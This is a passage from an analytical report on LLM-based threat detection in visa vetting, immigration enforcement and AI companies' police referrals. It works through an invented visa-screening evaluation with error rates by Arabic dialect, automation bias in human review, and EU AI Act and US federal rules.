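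AI companies also report their own users. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), classifiers and reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to work through a problem before answering, help flag conversations. Trained staff review the flagged conversations, and the company tells police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk" to others. Rijo notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) that the company did not break down the referrals by country or report how many led to charges. According to Wilkins's *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (2026), Anthropic has also reported at least one user, a Florida woman who now faces a felony charge.

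| Use | Is an LLM known to be involved? | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| State Department reviews of student visa holders | No, officials have said only "AI" | Not disclosed |
| CBP searches of travellers' accounts | No | Not disclosed |
| ICE tip line | Yes | Any, summarised in English |
| ICE's Zignal Labs software | No | Not disclosed |
| Israeli military intelligence | Yes, though its use in operations was unconfirmed in 2025 | Arabic |
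| OpenAI's referrals to police | Yes, for flagging conversations | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic's referral to police | No | Not disclosed |

None of these organisations appears to have published error rates by language for these uses. OpenAI could do so in its first community safety report, due in early 2027, but Rijo found no commitment to any particular figures. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page does give some counts, including 146 government requests for the content of users' conversations or files in the first half of 2026, and 28 emergency requests.

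### Why a threat label is not a forecast of violence

Suppose 1,000 people post real threats, and ten of them later attack someone. Another 30 people attack without having posted a threat. A classifier that identified threats perfectly would flag all 1,000 people who posted one, 990 of whom never attack anyone, and would miss 30 of the 40 attackers. If it were used to predict violence, it would have a precision of 1% and a false negative rate of 75%.

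One of OpenAI's cases shows how hard it is to predict violence from what someone says. A Florida man told ChatGPT that he had bought guns and would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and he pleaded guilty (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*). His lawyer said that he owned no guns. The plea doesn't show whether he would have carried out the plan, and his arrest makes it impossible to find out.

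In the other case, OpenAI's software flagged an account in June 2025, and its reviewers banned the user but didn't tell the police. OpenAI later wrote to a Canadian minister that the reviewers had found no "credible and imminent planning". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that Canadian police allege the user killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge eight months after the account was flagged. Without seeing the conversations, an outsider can't tell whether the reviewers misread a threat or whether the conversations contained none.

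Police can act on a threat without predicting violence, because making one is often a crime and frightens the person who receives it. But an officer who treats the classifier's score as the chance of an attack is using it in a way nobody has tested. Testing that use would mean following flagged and unflagged people over time, and even then arrests would prevent some of the attacks the study was trying to count.

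Similarly, a score good enough to rank a review queue may not be good enough to support a refusal or an arrest. A queue works well if threats tend to rank above harmless messages, and a mistake takes some of a reviewer's time and perhaps delays the writer's case. Good ranking is not evidence that the score is right about a particular visa applicant at a fixed threshold, or that the applicant's words are a proper reason to refuse, and a visa refusal requires both.

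### The evaluation sequence

An operator should set the pass conditions before seeing any results, because someone who has already paid for the system can easily find a 6% error rate acceptable. If the system fails a condition, the operator should not use it for the purpose and dialect tested until someone has fixed the problem.

| Step | Go on if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use | The operator has named the decision, who makes it and what a flag leads to | The purpose is vague, or officials may reuse the score for another decision |
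| 2. Definition | The labels record what the decision is about | The rule concerns praise or political support, but the labels record threats |
| 3. Population | The test texts come from the people, platforms and dialects that the system will read | A dialect is missing, or its texts come only from a keyword search |
| 4. Labels | Native speakers of each dialect labelled its texts, and the panels are about equally strict | People who don't know the dialect supplied the labels |
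| 5. Error rates | Both 95% intervals lie below the limits, in every dialect | Either interval goes above its limit |
| 6. Matched tests | Changing only the dialect or script changes few answers, with no clear direction | One version gets clearly more false flags or missed threats |
| 7. Whole pipeline | The final human decisions meet their own error limits | Reviewers confirm too many false flags or dismiss too many real threats |
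| 8. Appeal | People can see the words held against them and reply before the decision takes effect | They can't find out the reason |
| 9. Changes | Each new version passes steps 5 to 7 again | The model, prompt, translator or threshold changes without a retest |

A wide interval at step 5 means the operator doesn't know whether the system works well or badly in that dialect. The system isn't ready for use there until more data settles the question.

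The second step would stop some current uses. The State Department revoked six foreigners' visas over comments about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, according to Reuters' *US to vet social media of foreign journalists applying for visas* (2026). Celebrating a killing isn't a threat, so even an accurate threat classifier would be the wrong tool for finding such comments.

### An invented visa system

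A consular agency wants to use an LLM to look for threats in the public posts of visa applicants from Egypt, Morocco and Sudan. Currently, officers who know the dialects read the accounts of a random tenth of applicants. The vendor suggests using the LLM's flags to choose which accounts officers read and to refuse visas. The agency evaluates these two uses separately.

The vendor reports that the system wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless posts. If an applicant has 1,000 harmless posts and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrongly flagged is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The chance is probably lower in practice, because errors on one person's posts tend to cluster. The agency counts flagged applicants instead of flagged posts because the consequences fall on applicants.

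The agency collects accounts from real applicants and adds some that are known to contain threats. Native speakers label them all. The agency accepts a false positive rate of at most 3% and a false negative rate of at most 15%, and requires the whole 95% interval for each rate to be below its limit.

| Dialect | Harmless accounts flagged | False positive rate | Threatening accounts missed | False negative rate | Result |
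|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 40 of 2,000 | 2.0% (1.5–2.7%) | 24 of 300 | 8% (5–12%) | Pass |
| Moroccan | 120 of 2,000 | 6.0% (5.0–7.1%) | 54 of 300 | 18% (14–23%) | Stop |
| Sudanese | 3 of 150 | 2.0% (0.7–5.7%) | 1 of 12 | 8% (1–35%) | Too little data |

Twelve threatening Sudanese accounts are too few to rule out that the system misses a third of Sudanese threats, even though the Sudanese rates look the same as the Egyptian ones and a vendor might well present them that way. The agency therefore keeps the random check for Sudanese applicants while it collects more accounts. Reading every Sudanese account to deal with the uncertainty would subject Sudanese applicants to more scrutiny because the agency lacked data on their dialect.

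All the test accounts were in Arabic script. To check whether the Egyptian result extends to Arabizi, native speakers write each of 200 threats in both scripts. The system misses four threats only when they are written in Arabic script and 30 only when they are written in Arabizi, a split much too uneven to attribute to chance. Egyptians who post in Arabizi therefore also stay with the random check.

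Suppose 100,000 Egyptians who write in Arabic script apply for visas, and 100 of them have posted a threat. The system flags 92 of those 100 and also 1,998 harmless applicants, so only 4% of its flags are right. This is still a good result for choosing which accounts to read, because officers find most of the threats by reading 2,090 accounts instead of 100,000. But if the agency refused visas on the flag alone, it would turn away nearly 2,000 people who had threatened nobody.

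Step 7 tests what officers decide when they review flagged accounts. Two groups of officers each review 200 harmless Egyptian accounts and 100 threatening ones that the system has flagged. The group that sees English translations confirms 90 of the harmless accounts and 96 of the threatening ones as threats. The group that reads the Arabic confirms 10 of the harmless accounts and 94 of the threatening ones. Applied to the 100,000 applicants, those rates give the following results.

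| Basis for the decision | Real threats identified | Harmless applicants treated as threats | Share of findings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag alone | 92 | 1,998 | 4% |
| Flag, then an officer with an English translation | 88 | 899 | 9% |
| Flag, then an officer who reads Egyptian | 86 | 100 | 46% |

Even with officers who read Egyptian Arabic, more than half the people found to have made a threat would not have made one. The agency therefore drops its plan to refuse visas based on these findings. It still uses the system to choose which Egyptian accounts to read, but an officer who finds an apparent threat must show the applicant the original post and ask about it.

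Letting applicants reply corrects only some of the errors. If 40 of the 100 wrongly suspected applicants answer and officers accept 36 of their explanations, 64 still have a false finding against them. Some of the 60 who don't answer won't have understood the letter, and others will have given up on the trip. Officers therefore can't treat silence as an admission and need other evidence before refusing an applicant.

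Six months later the vendor replaces the LLM. The new version is more accurate on average, but it flags 70 of the same 2,000 harmless Egyptian accounts, up from 40. Its false positive rate is 3.5%, with an interval of 2.8% to 4.4%, so it fails. The agency can keep the old model or return to random checks. An agency that uses a commercial LLM, as ICE does for its tip line, needs a contract that requires the provider to announce such changes in advance.

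### Does human review cure the errors?

When people worry about automated readings, officials often answer that a person checks the result. USCIS said this about its vetting, and DHS wrote in its entry for the CBP tool that an officer reviews everything. The invented test shows why this answer is incomplete, because the benefit of review depended almost entirely on whether the officers could read the original posts.

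One problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when other evidence points against it. Just Security calls the tendency well documented. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to about 45%.

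The evidence from government work is more mixed. In three Dutch experiments with more than 2,800 participants, one of them with civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found that people followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than a human expert's. This offers some reassurance that people don't defer to computers in particular, but it doesn't show that reviewers resist bad advice from either source. Neither study tested judgments of threats, so an agency has to measure how the flag affects its own officers, which it can do by hiding the flag from half of them and comparing the two groups' decisions on the same accounts.

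The problem is worse when reviewers can't read the original language. The radiologists could see the scan, but a reviewer who doesn't know Arabic sees only the translation or summary, as in the arrest over "good morning". ICE analysts can ask for a full translation of a tip, but a second machine translation may repeat the first one's error. Training these reviewers to be sceptical would help little, because they have nothing to check the English against.

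Review also can't catch threats that the software misses, and reviewers sometimes dismiss correct warnings. Since the Tumbler Ridge case came to light, OpenAI has said that it had already loosened its criteria for police referral, so that a user need not name a target, a method and a time. Q107's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company believes the new criteria would have led to a referral. That may be true, but OpenAI will also refer more harmless people under looser criteria, and it has published no figures on how many.

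A test of the whole pipeline should also include the file that the police receive. OpenAI reported a Brazilian farmer to the FBI over conversations about killing his son and attacking police officers, and Brazilian authorities held him for 54 days. He denies guilt. According to Rijo, the farmer's lawyer complains that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The meaning of a message such as "yes, do that" depends on the question it answers.

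### The case for screening anyway

Supporters of these systems can fairly point out that the alternative, unaided human review, also produces mistakes. Even native speakers of Arabic can misread other dialects and disagree about posts in their own. An officer who never sees a computer's suggestion may still distrust an applicant because of a name or a beard.

Without screening, nobody reads most of the messages. Software brought the Tumbler Ridge account to the attention of OpenAI's reviewers. The company couldn't have employed enough people to read everyone's conversations, and most users would rightly object if it tried.

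Under the random check, the invented agency's officers read 10,000 of the 100,000 Egyptian accounts. These contain about ten threats, and the officers recognise nine. If they also mistake 1% of the harmless accounts for threats, they wrongly suspect about 100 people. With the system, they read 2,090 accounts, find 86 threats and also wrongly suspect about 100 people. On these figures, refusing to use the system would miss 77 more threats without reducing the number of people wrongly suspected.

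I think this is a strong argument for using the system to choose which Egyptian accounts to read.

The argument for using the system is weaker for dialects that have failed the tests. If the system flags 6% of harmless Moroccans and 2% of harmless Egyptians, Moroccans will wait longer for visas because the software is less accurate on their dialect. The argument is also weaker for refusals and arrests, where the system should be compared with a careful officer who has read the whole account, since that is the standard a person can reasonably expect.

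Different officers tend to misread different things, so a second officer can correct the first one's unfair reading of an applicant. But a single LLM that takes *to'borni* literally will do so for every Levantine applicant who uses the endearment, at every consulate that uses the model, and running it again will usually repeat the mistake.

*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) sensibly argues that the law should require companies to report clear threats to police and that an independent panel of experts should decide the hard cases. The panel would need members who know the user's dialect, or it would face the same problem as the English-reading officers.

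### What EU and US rules require

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The ban probably wouldn't cover a classifier that labels a particular message as a threat, but it could cover a "dangerousness" score built from a person's posting habits.

The Act also has a "high-risk" category, which includes several police uses of AI, as well as AI that authorities use to help examine visa and asylum applications or to assess the security risk a traveller poses. Developers must use test data that represents the people and places the system is meant for, state its accuracy, and make it possible for a person to oversee the system and stay aware of automation bias. The Act doesn't explicitly require separate error rates for each language or dialect, but a developer would probably have to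 test a visa system on Moroccan Arabic to show that it suits Moroccans. The public may never see the results, because police and migration systems go into a closed part of the EU's register.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for these uses, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. An agency should check the current consolidated text before relying on either date.

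The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. OpenAI's own screening is probably not high-risk under the Act, because the police category covers tools that police use or that others use on their behalf. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large platforms to report indicators of their automated moderation's accuracy for each official EU language, so the requirement doesn't cover Arabic.

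In the United States, the White House Office of Management and Budget sets the main rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counted 35 such uses in law enforcement at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), agencies must test these systems before deployment, assess and monitor their effects, train staff, and provide safeguards and appeals. FedScoop doesn't list error rates by language among the requirements.

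Agencies had to comply by 3 April 2026 or safely discontinue the system. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in size and length, among other conditions. DHS's original list, published in January, showed the CBP social media tool in use while its testing and impact assessment were still "in-progress". DHS didn't post an update until July, when it generally filled in the missing information for its high-impact systems. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* reported before the deadline that the FBI hadn't finished its impact assessments either.

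The words "principal basis" leave a large gap in coverage. DHS rates the ICE tip line as not high-impact, even though the LLM's summary is the first thing an analyst reads. Just Security criticised DHS for reasoning that other tools were harmless to people's rights because a human reviews the output. An agency can therefore cite human review as a reason not to test a system, even though only testing can show whether the review works.

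Appeals can't be relied on to correct every error. USCIS says it generally lets applicants respond before it denies an application because of social media posts, but it makes an exception for discretionary denials overseas. Fennemore warns that consulates may refuse a visa under a general provision without explaining the concern in detail. An applicant in Casablanca whose joke about a football match was mistranslated as a threat might never learn which post to explain.
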